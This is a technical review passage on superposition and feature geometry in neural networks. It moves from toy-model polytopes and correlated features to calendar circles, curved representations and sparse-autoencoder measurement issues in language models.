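Chen and colleagues therefore proposed only a one-way link. Under their "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", each transition during training has a counterpart in Bayesian learning as data are added, but some Bayesian transitions never occur in training. In support of this, the estimated learning coefficient rose whenever the loss dropped in the training runs, and free-energy calculations suggest Bayesian counterparts for all but two of the listed transitions. The calculations were inconclusive for those two.

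The estimates of λ are rough. Specially tuned settings gave 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, whose exact values are 7 and 8.5. The settings used during training gave negative estimates for some high-loss plateaus, which are impossible for a true learning coefficient, but the estimates still put the arrangements in the right order.

Later work has not proved the link. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theory as holding exactly for Bayesian learning but not directly for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also calls the connection to gradient descent conjectural.

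*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) used 60 trained toy models of superposition to test whether the time before a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The fitted trend went against the hypothesis but reversed under a different method of detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. The hypothesis draws on a theory of chemical reaction rates, in which the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states. The experiment measured only the difference in free energy between the states, which for the pentagon and hexagon would miss the main obstacle, the barrier between them.

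### Pentagons and hexagons from random starts

Training can still reach the hexagon from some starting points. Jain (2025), in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, trained models from random weights, with six equally important features and two dimensions. Some seeds gave a pentagon and others a hexagon. The study gives a "sparsity value" of 0.057, which appears to be the activation probability p.

Jain first gives a theoretical argument for expecting pentagons, based on a notebook by Tom Henighan of Anthropic. In this argument, loss comes from dropped features and from interference between neighbouring stored ones, and it is lowest when five features are stored, regardless of the total number. Jain acknowledges that the argument relies on simplifying assumptions.

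The exact losses in the one-active limit contradict this conclusion, because the hexagon and the heptagon both reduce H by more than the pentagon does. Five would be correct for a model without biases, so leaving out the bias, or not fully optimising it, would explain the result, although another simplification could have caused the mistake instead.

The lengths of the trained vectors support the exact solutions. Jain measured the size of W, the square root of the sum of all squared lengths, and expected it to be at most √5, about 2.24. It levelled off at about 2.5 for the pentagon and reached 3 for the hexagon. The √5 bound holds only for five vectors of length 1. The best lengths in the one-active limit would give 2.62 for the pentagon and 3.23 for the hexagon. The trained values are somewhat smaller, as expected when several features are sometimes active together.

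Those inputs also affect which shape is better. At p = 0.057, inputs with two active features are about 15% as common as inputs with one, and they cause more error in the hexagon. A rough calculation that includes up to three active features, and lets each shape readjust its common length and bias, gives a loss of about 0.029 for both shapes. The hexagon's loss is perhaps 2% lower, compared with 30% lower in the limit of very rare features. Jain's pentagons may therefore be only slightly worse than the hexagons. Training with a smaller p would show more clearly whether it misses the optimum.

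To find out why some runs leave a feature out, Jain tracked each feature's loss and gradient size. In a run that ended in a pentagon, one feature had a high loss but a small gradient throughout training. Jain concluded that the feature was stuck at a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some direction.

However, a small gradient can occur at a local minimum or in a flat region as well as near a saddle point. In the one-active limit, the pentagon is a local minimum. The same is probably true at p = 0.057 when the dropped feature's bias equals its mean, because giving that feature a short vector would still add more error through false signals than it removes. The measurements show that the feature stopped learning, but the saddle-point explanation does not fit the exact loss.

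A further experiment gives stronger evidence about initialisation. Jain took the starting weights of a run that had ended in a pentagon and replaced only the two for the feature the pentagon left out with that feature's starting weights from a run that had ended in a hexagon. The new run ended in a hexagon, so changing one feature's starting weights was enough to change the final shape, at least for this pair of seeds.

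The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain stochastic gradient descent left features unlearned and produced no superposition at any setting that Jain tried. RMSProp, Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, all produced superposition. The seed determined whether each of these three reached a pentagon or a hexagon, and the same seed could give different shapes with different optimisers.

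Chen and colleagues did reach pentagons with plain gradient descent, but under easier conditions. One set of their runs started from a square, so four features already had useful directions. Each of their inputs also contained an active feature, whereas with six features and p = 0.057, about 70% of inputs have none. Jain's runs plausibly failed because rare features were learned slowly, since the adaptive optimisers enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients.

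### More dimensions and spare dimensions

The outcome depends less on the seed in larger models. Guo and colleagues' runs with 10,000 features, for example, were nearly identical. One possible reason is that a vector has more directions in which to move around the others in higher dimensions. Averages over thousands of features also depend little on any single feature.

Such agreement doesn't prove that training has found the optimum, because antipodal pairs have lower loss than near-random arrangements when n = 2m and features are rare.

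Random initialization can make features share neurons even when a model has at least as many dimensions as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that Shi and colleagues describe. Several features can start out closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. A neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had too few dimensions to represent them separately.

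### Small training sets

In all the theory so far, the loss is an average over every possible input. With a limited training set, gradient descent instead minimises the average over that set, and the arrangement that minimises it can be completely different.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy models with 10,000 features and two dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, and they rescaled every input to length 1. They varied the number of training inputs, N, and used the whole training set at each of 50,000 steps. For some experiments, they trained models from several random seeds and kept the one with the lowest training loss, to avoid local minima.

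With few training inputs, the hidden vectors of those inputs formed a regular polygon with N corners, while the columns of W formed no recognisable pattern. The model had stored individual data points instead of features, so it reproduced its training data but did poorly on new inputs.

The earlier result for on/off features explains how this works. Each input has about ten active features, so two inputs have a feature in common only about 1% of the time, and most pairs are perpendicular. Suppose that all the training inputs X_k are perpendicular, and let h_k be the hidden vector of X_k. If W is the sum of the matrices h_k X_kᵀ, the readout for input i before the bias is

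$$W^TWX_i=\sum_k (h_k\cdot h_i)\,X_k$$

This has the same form as the toy model, with data points in place of features. Exactly one data point is present at a time, always with strength 1. As with on/off features, a plane can then hold any number of directions without error, limited only by numerical precision. Henighan and colleagues rescaled the inputs for this reason.

Models trained on many inputs stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate dataset sizes, the arrangements were messy, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent. This rise appeared in averages over four datasets at each size. It also appeared in models with more dimensions, and results depended less on the seed in models with more than three dimensions.

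The one-active formula gives a heptagon a lower loss than the pentagon, even with thousands of features to choose from. But the formula's assumptions don't hold in this experiment, because about ten features are active on each input and training included a pull towards small weights. The pentagon could be either the best arrangement under these conditions or only a local minimum.

In comments published with the report, two researchers described independent replications. Marius Hobbhahn found the same pattern with a tenth as many features and less sparse inputs. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but the models began to store features at about 20,000 inputs instead of 5,000, and neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference.

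Jermyn also tested what determines the training set size at which models switch to storing features. Changing the strength of weight decay had no effect on this size. For several activation probabilities, models switched once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, so rarer features require more data. This rule was less exact in models with more dimensions.

Repeating an input also changed the outcome. Two or three copies made no difference, but when one data point appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the model stored it next to four ordinary features, where the fifth would normally have been.

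## Correlated features and arrangements learned from real text

Every derivation so far assumes that features occur independently, but in text they do not. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same article. In those derivations, independence made the cross terms in the linear loss average to zero, fixed the probability that two given features are active together at p², and allowed Guo and colleagues to treat interference as noise unrelated to the feature's own value.

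### Two features that share a line

The simplest case is again two equally important features in one dimension. Each is active with probability p, and both are active with probability q. Independent features have q = p², features that always occur together have q = p, and features that never occur together have q = 0. The values of active features are still independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

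The model can drop one of the two features, store both as an antipodal pair, or merge them by giving each a weight of 1/√2, as in McGrath's averaging solution.

| Arrangement | Loss | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | q/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| Merged into one direction | p/3 − q/4 | p/12 | p/3 |
| One feature dropped | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |

Merging two features is the best option if they always occur together, and an antipodal pair is the worst. The antipodal pair has no loss if the features never occur together, however common they are.

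Between these extremes, the antipodal pair has a lower loss than merging when q/p is below 4/7, meaning that when one feature is active, the other is active less than about 57% of the time. For on/off features, the limit is 1/3. Both limits match the earlier thresholds for independent features, where q/p equals p. An antipodal pair can therefore have the lower loss even when its features are fairly correlated.

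### The 2022 experiments

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on both extremes of correlation. The features in their correlated sets are all active or all inactive, while at most one feature in each anticorrelated set is active at a time.

With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the models formed a square in which the two members of each pair were at right angles. Each feature is then opposite a member of the other pair, so the loss is 2p²/3, the same as for four independent features. Placing the members of a pair opposite each other would raise the loss to 2p/3, twenty times as much at p = 0.05. With two anticorrelated pairs, the models placed the members of each pair opposite each other.

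A larger model represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Features overlapped across sets but were almost perpendicular within each set. In this data an input has 0, 10 or 20 active features, so the one-active limit never applies. The corresponding case is an input with one active set, which the model reproduces without error if the features within a set are perpendicular and no overlap across sets is positive.

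Three correlated pairs in a plane do not leave enough room for this, so the models formed a hexagon with correlated features side by side. The bias helps explain why. In the hexagon that Chen and colleagues derived for independent features, the bias subtracts 0.62 from each readout. An active neighbour adds back 0.44 on average, whereas an active feature 120° away subtracts another 0.44 and one directly opposite subtracts 0.87.

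As these features became more common, the pairs merged one after another:

| Activation probability p | Arrangement of the three correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| About 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| About 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| About 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above about 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, or components, in which data vary most. For a correlated pair of features, the first component is their sum and the second is their difference. Merging the pair into one direction keeps the sum but loses the difference, which accounts for an eighth of the variance when the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

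The four-feature square gives a rough estimate of when merging features lowers the loss. Merging both of its pairs gives a loss of p/6, which is less than the square's 2p²/3 when p exceeds 1/4.

Correlations can also make the learned arrangement depend less on the random start. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear classifiers with seven classes and two hidden dimensions. With independent inputs, the angles between class directions varied widely from seed to seed. When the inputs for two classes were active together, their directions became perpendicular, while the other directions could still vary. When neighbouring classes on a ring tended to be active together, every seed gave nearly the same arrangement, with the classes in the same cyclic order.

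### When interference carries the signal

Merging is an extreme case of what *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls constructive interference. If two features tend to occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, so overlap between them can improve the reconstruction.

The linear model shows this exactly. For features measured from their means, Shi and colleagues write the loss of a linear readout in terms of the covariance matrix Σ. With shared weights it becomes

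$$L=\mathrm{tr}\big[(W^TW-I)\,\Sigma\,(W^TW-I)^T\big]$$

If the features are independent and have equal variance, Σ is a multiple of the identity, and the loss is the sum of squares derived at the start. If the features are correlated, the products of different features no longer average to zero, and the best WᵀW is the projection onto the first m principal components.

Suppose the data vary in only m directions. The projection then reproduces every input exactly. Feature i contributes |W_i|²x_i to its own readout, so the interference must supply the remainder:

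$$\sum_{j\ne i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j=(1-|W_i|^2)\,x_i$$

If twelve features are spaced evenly around a circle and their values always follow a cosine wave around it, the data vary in only two directions. The best vectors form a circle in the plane, each with a squared length of 1/6. Each feature then contributes one sixth of its own readout, and the other eleven contribute the remaining five sixths. The assumption that interference is unrelated to the signal fails completely here because the two are proportional.

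Prieto and colleagues say that an overlapping feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder can recover it to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. An antipodal pair of rare, independent features is an example of non-linear superposition.

Real data are rarely confined to m directions. The variance outside them produces errors, including false signals on inactive features. A negative bias with a ReLU can remove some of these false signals, so a single model can use both mechanisms.

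### Why weight decay and narrow layers favour projection

The two mechanisms need weights of very different sizes. The sum of the squared lengths is the trace of WᵀW, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues. A projection onto m directions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A model that filters interference instead needs a squared length of about 1 for every feature it stores. If it stores all n features, then

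$$\sum_i|W_i|^2\approx n\ \text{(filtering)},\qquad \sum_i|W_i|^2=m\ \text{(projection)}$$

For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the first sum is fifty times the second.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step, which is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty γΣ|W_i|² to the loss. Let R be the variance outside the first m principal components and F the reconstruction loss of the filtering solution. Projection has the lower total if

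$$R-F<\gamma\,(n-m)$$

More weight decay raises the right-hand side, and so does a narrower layer. A narrower layer also raises F, because more features have to share each dimension, and it raises R, but only slightly if a few directions hold most of the variance.

With independent features of equal variance v, R is v(n − m), so projection is better only if γ is close to v or larger. Storing even a single feature in its own dimension then has little or no net benefit, because it lowers the loss by v but adds a penalty of γ.

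When features are independent, weight decay reduces the weights by causing the model to drop features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, models with 1,000 independent features of unequal frequency and m dimensions, with m between 10 and 100, stored nearly all the features when weight decay was weak or negative, but only about m of them when it was strong. The total squared length of the feature vectors is m both when m features each have their own dimension and when the weights form a projection, so small weights alone are not evidence of constructive interference.

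The effect on dimension also appears outside autoencoders. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a 384-dimensional embedding on a ten-class dataset. As they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the representation fell from 29 to 6.

### Twelve features with cyclic correlations

To see how the two mechanisms compete, Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU autoencoders on twelve on/off features arranged like the months of the year. For each input, they picked a month, added a little noise to its position, and made each feature more likely to be active the closer it was to the resulting position.

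The linear model always projected onto the principal components. The ReLU model formed the same circular pattern up to m = 5. From m = 6 to m = 10 it formed antipodal pairs, and at m = 12 every feature had its own dimension.

The loss formulas predict a switch at about this point. With the default settings in the paper's appendix, each feature is active 36% of the time, and two features on opposite sides of the circle are both active on only 0.5% of inputs. If they were independent, it would be 13%. The next table compares the linear projection with m pairs of opposite features, using unit vectors and dropping the rest:

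| Dimensions m | Loss of the projection | Loss of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

At m = 5, the pairs and the projection have similar losses, and the ReLU lowers the projection's loss a little further by removing negative outputs. At m = 6, the pairs can hold all twelve features, which is the limit of 2m from the one-active problem, and their loss drops to about a seventh of the projection's.

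Unlike before, the pairs form here because opposite features almost never occur together. Independent on/off features that are active 36% of the time would be too common to share a line, since their threshold is 1/3. The experiment breaks the assumptions of both independence and rarity, but antipodal pairs are still the better solution once they can hold every feature.

Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with correlations based on a figure of eight and on a sphere. Again, the linear and ReLU models had similar overlaps in two or three dimensions, but their overlaps differed in wider layers.

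### Ten thousand words from WikiText-103

The same team then replaced the synthetic features with words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed common function words, kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained, and merged every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one input. Feature i is 1 if word i occurs anywhere in the input and 0 otherwise. They trained the usual ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million such inputs. The features are known exactly, as in the toy model, but their frequencies and correlations come from real text.

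With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay, as the comparison of weight sizes predicts. Three different methods of plotting the vectors in two dimensions all showed the clusters, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

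Words clustered by meaning even when the model reconstructed them badly, recovering less than 30% of their variance. The model had apparently learned the directions shared by words in a topic before it had enough capacity to represent the individual words.

The reconstructions also show constructive interference. The model barely reconstructs "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input. On real text, the model recovers more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the validation inputs that contain "Beatles". When those words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. Similarly, "Christmas" alone gives an output of only about 0.2, and words such as "December" raise it. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

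In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. The month columns of the data formed the same circle. No two month vectors were exactly perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovered 98% of the months' variance, so they meet the team's definition of linear superposition.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose the twelve vectors have equal lengths, and their overlaps depend only on the number of months between them and are largest for neighbours. The first two principal components are then typically a sine and a cosine, which give a perfect circle even if every overlap is tiny. The circle therefore shows the order of the overlaps but not their size. A linear decoder's success doesn't show their size either, because it also works well on nearly perpendicular features.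 The size matters because, in the team's own measurements, the months approached right angles as the layer became wider, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove the corresponding result for word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, the components of the embeddings are sines and cosines of the time of year, which place the months on a circle. The circle remained when they removed every sentence containing two months, because many other words also vary with the season. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to other symmetries, including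 one that produces a sphere.

Circles can form even without correlation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using data in which no two numbers were correlated. Its number vectors still formed circles, because the network used sines and cosines of the numbers to compute the answer.

### Whether the polytopes survive

The earlier solutions remain exact for independent features, and the antipodal pair still holds under moderate correlation and mutual exclusion. The argument for triangles, pentagons and larger polygons is weaker when features are correlated, because it depends on all features being interchangeable. Correlations make some features better neighbours than others, so they determine at least the order of the features around the polygon.

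The word model is better compared with nearly random directions than with polytopes. It has 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, where pairs could hold only 1,600 words, and the theory predicts nearly random directions for many independent features. The semantic clusters contradict that prediction, because words that occur together overlap more than random directions would.

Filtering is still important in this model. With 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 presumably missed the threshold with either kind of decoder. The 522 are the most frequent words, and some of them may be close to having their own dimensions. We therefore can't tell from the count how many rely on constructive interference.

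With longer stretches of text, the model relies more on projection. As the team merged more lines into each input, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output. Nobody has yet derived the point at which a model with many unequally correlated features should switch from one mechanism to the other.

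## Feature geometry in language models compared with the predictions

The experimenters chose the word model's features. In a language model, researchers can read the weights and record the activations (the hidden vectors that an input produces), but they have to infer the features. Any comparison with the solved optima therefore depends on which directions they treat as features.

### What the optima predict at this scale

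Suppose a model has 50,000 features in 768 dimensions, about the vocabulary size and width of the smallest GPT-2 model. If the shapes from small toy models carried over, a feature would have one partner with a cosine of −1, or a few neighbours at the angles of a pentagon or an antiprism, and would be perpendicular to all other features. Capacities would cluster at 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. The model could store only a small minority of its features in these shapes. Only 1,536 features would fit as opposite pairs, and because total capacity cannot exceed 768, the average over all 50,000 features is at most about 0.015 of a dimension.

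The large-scale theory instead predicts that this many independent features will have nearly random directions. Their squared cosines then average about 1/m, or 0.0013, so a typical cosine has a magnitude of about 0.036.

Antipodal partners would be easy to find if one knew the feature directions. Among 50,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the two most nearly opposite typically have a cosine of about −0.2, so a single pair at −0.95 would stand out. None of the studies below ran this test. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports pairs, triangles, pentagons and antiprisms only from trained toy models. Prieto and colleagues mention work in which categorical features in language models form polytopes, but note that these differ from the regular polytopes of the toy models.

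### Overlaps between token vectors

The final layer of a language model, called the language model head, has one row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). It scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's row with the hidden vector. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats tokens as features and these rows as their directions. The researchers analyzed the heads of four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2. They scaled every row to length 1, computed the absolute cosine between every pair of rows, and calculated the mean squared cosine from the mean and variance of these values.

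This mean fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were noisy and the team did not fit a line to them. An exact 1/m law would give 0.0013 at a width of 768 and 0.00012 at a width of 8,192.

The result agrees with the near-random prediction, but it is a weak test, because some highly organised arrangements give nearly the same average. For 50,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions:

| Arrangement | Mean squared cosine | Mean absolute cosine |
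|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.00130 | 0.029 |
| 25,000 antipodal pairs along random lines | 0.00132 | 0.029 |
| About 65 vectors along each of 768 perpendicular axes | 0.00128 | 0.0013 |

Even if every token had an exact antipodal partner, the mean squared cosine would rise by less than 2%. The last row describes extreme clustering but has the same mean square as random directions, because both are close to the Welch minimum. The mean absolute cosine would reveal this kind of clustering, but neither average would reveal antipodal pairs. Absolute values also discard the cosine's sign, which matters a lot in the ReLU model.

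The 1/m trend rules out a strong common direction. If all token vectors leaned the same way, so that their cosines averaged 0.1, the mean squared cosine would be at least 0.01 at every width. Small groups of related tokens could still have similar vectors, because a dozen tokens with cosines of 0.3 to one another would raise the mean squared cosine for each of them by only about 0.00002.

No row had a length of zero, so the team concluded that the models represent every token. But the head's loss differs from the toy model's because it penalises any probability given to a wrong token. The team suggests that this loss favours nonzero vectors even for unimportant tokens, so the lengths don't show whether a model has dropped a token in the toy model's sense.

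Tokens are also not independent. Both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", so the hidden vector for that phrase has to give both a high score. The team expects this to pull such tokens slightly closer together.

### Days and months in a circle

To look for features other than tokens, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations. It expands each hidden vector h into a long list of mostly zero values and then rebuilds h from that list. With an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D, it minimises

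$$\|h-D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)\|_0$$

The last term counts the active entries, and λ sets the penalty for each one. In practice, researchers replace the count with a penalty that gradient descent can minimize. Each column of D is a direction in the model's hidden space, and they usually treat it as a candidate feature.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the columns of D by cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activations using only its directions and looked at the principal components of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

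The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Independent features would not explain why seven points around a circle follow calendar order, even if the points look like the heptagon of the one-active limit. Seven equally spaced features can go around a circle in 360 different orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and twelve can do so in almost 20 million. The toy model with independent features has the same loss for all of them. Correlations between features make the loss depend on the order, as they did for the months in the word model.

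Language models can also use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The team then moved a day's representation to another point on the circle in an early layer and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. This changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation.

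GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. A model can have a calendar circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic, which is consistent with the circles coming from word statistics. The circles' role in larger models is also less certain than the 2024 interventions suggest. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites newer work by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

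### Whether the space between the days means anything

If the weekday circle represents continuous time, points between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to times such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late" on a given day moved the representation towards the next day and "very early" moved it towards the previous one.

Gupta and colleagues tested this idea directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found similar shifts, but explicit clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

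They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as a sentence about when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the weekday halfway towards the next or previous day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, a direction outside the ring's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. This means the model stores the time of day almost entirely outside the ring's plane.

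The spaces between days also looked empty in ordinary text. The team collected web excerpts that ended in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. The points for each day were initially scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters. Prompts that left the day ambiguous between two options mostly moved the representation inwards along one day's spoke, rather than into the gaps between days.

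When the team moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps, activations in later layers changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. This suggests seven discrete states, although part of the pattern came from the scores of the weekday tokens. The team notes that days are already discrete, so a concept like colour might behave differently.

These results also affect how to count features. Engels and colleagues define a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or never active together. Seven fixed points fail the strict version of this test because a line through two of them separates those two days from the rest. The weekday ring may therefore be closer to seven features in a meaningful order than to one continuous two-dimensional feature. Apart from the order, that would make it more like a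 toy-model polygon than it first appeared.

### Clusters and curves

Sparse autoencoders also find groups of related features that point in similar directions. Prieto and colleagues cite two such studies of language models, from 2023 and 2024, as evidence against the view that features spread out to minimise their overlaps.

Language models also depart from the predictions by representing some quantities along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

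A relative of the sparse autoencoder represented the same curve with ten of its 10 million features. Each of the ten responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and about two were active at a time. Removing the curve's subspace from the model greatly raised the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another changed whether the model broke the line.

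The cosines along the curve followed a pattern that the team calls ringing. Nearby counts had positive cosines, more distant ones had negative cosines, and still more distant ones had positive cosines again. The team explained this with a simple model in which each of many points on a circle should be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all others. This ideal pattern needs many dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five largest principal components, which for evenly spaced points are a constant and the first two frequencies of sine and cosine waves. If each point should resemble only its close neighbours, these five have nearly equal weight, and the cosine between two points at an angle θ on the circle is about

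$$\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

It is 1 at 0°, falls to 0 at 72° and −0.25 at about 104°, and then rises to 0.2 at 180°.

This is the same kind of low-rank approximation as in the linear autoencoder, where the target was the identity matrix and many arrangements were equally good. Here the target specifies which points should resemble each other, which fixes their order and produces the ripples. The solved optima don't predict the curve because they were derived for the wrong target, though the mathematics of limited dimensions still applies.

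Curvature also doesn't help the toy autoencoder, because it only copies its input, but Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the current count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that rotate the curve for one quantity to line up with the curve for the other at a small offset, so the match is strongest just before the line is full. This rotation requires more than one dimension. Placing 150 positions along one dimension would also leave little room between them unless the vectors varied enormously in length.

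### How the choice of directions affects the geometry

The same curve shows why it is hard to measure capacity in a language model. If the ten dictionary features lie entirely in the curve's six dimensions, their average capacity is at most 0.6. If each of the 150 counts is a feature, the average is at most 0.04. One could also call the whole curve a single feature. The theory's predicted fractions mean little until researchers choose one of these descriptions.

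Errors in the list of features change the measured capacities even for the simplest shape, an antipodal pair. If a method misses one member of the pair, the other appears to have a capacity of 1 instead of 1/2. If it finds one member twice, all three listed directions have a measured capacity of 1/3, which looks like a different arrangement.

Sparse autoencoders can make both kinds of error, and their objective explains the duplicates. Suppose a model represents a quantity as a circle in a plane. Two directions could span the plane, but both would usually have to be active to reconstruct a point. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder is likely to learn many similar directions around the circle instead. Their method for finding circles relies on this tendency. A cluster of learned directions can therefore come from one feature that the autoencoder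 has divided, rather than from many related features in the model.

Antipodal pairs cause a different problem, because matching each feature to the learned direction with the largest absolute cosine treats opposite directions as equally good. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used this method on sparse autoencoders trained on a toy model with known features. Twenty-two features passed the usual threshold of 0.90, but some of their matched directions never became active when the feature was present. This happened for two of the 22 features in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 in a poorly trained one.

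The audit traces the failures in good autoencoders to antipodal pairs. This probably happens because the best match for one member of a pair can be the direction that responds to its partner. A common way of checking sparse autoencoders thus ignores sign, which is needed to find antipodal pairs.

The audit also applied its method to a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a good match among the learned directions, and one of these matches never became active. A few directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The sample is small, and the audit did not test whether GPT-2 contains antipodal pairs.

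Good evaluation scores do not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's directions match the language model's features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Such evaluations therefore cannot show that the angles between learned directions match those between the model's own features. This makes the near-random prediction especially hard to test, because directions that start out random may have near-random overlaps whatever the model's features look like.

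Theoretical results on sparse autoencoders give similar reasons for caution. Shi and colleagues cite one study showing that, in the settings it analysed, the best sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Other work proves that a modified autoencoder recovers the features, but the proof assumes that the activations follow a particular model. Nobody can yet verify these conditions for the unknown features of a language model.

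Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a known variable, such as the weekday or the number of characters. They can then average the activations for each value and intervene on the result without relying on a dictionary. But this method can only test structures that someone has thought to look for, and it provides little evidence of how common such structures are.

### Mendel's argument and the replies

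Jake Mendel argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the positions of features carry information of their own. "SAE" stands for sparse autoencoder.

Mendel starts with a test of understanding in which someone tries to rebuild a model's activation space from a perfect list of its features, with a description of each and of when it is active. They also have to choose a direction for each feature. If superposition were the whole explanation, any nearly perpendicular arrangement would work, perhaps after adjusting for correlations. Mendel expects a space rebuilt this way to be less useful to the model than the original.

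Mendel's main evidence is that days and months lie in calendar order. He also points to plots of sparse autoencoder directions, which show rich structure instead of random noise, and to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several related ones. The full matrix of directions would reproduce the space, but Mendel does not count it as an explanation because nobody understands what it contains.

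The circles also appear in averages of ordinary activations, so the evidence for them does not depend on a dictionary. Feature splitting and the plots are weaker evidence about the language model because the sparsity penalty alone can produce groups of similar directions. Mendel similarly suggests that if activations are arranged by meaning, they will form clusters, and a sparse autoencoder could succeed by finding these clusters even if the model does not compute with them.

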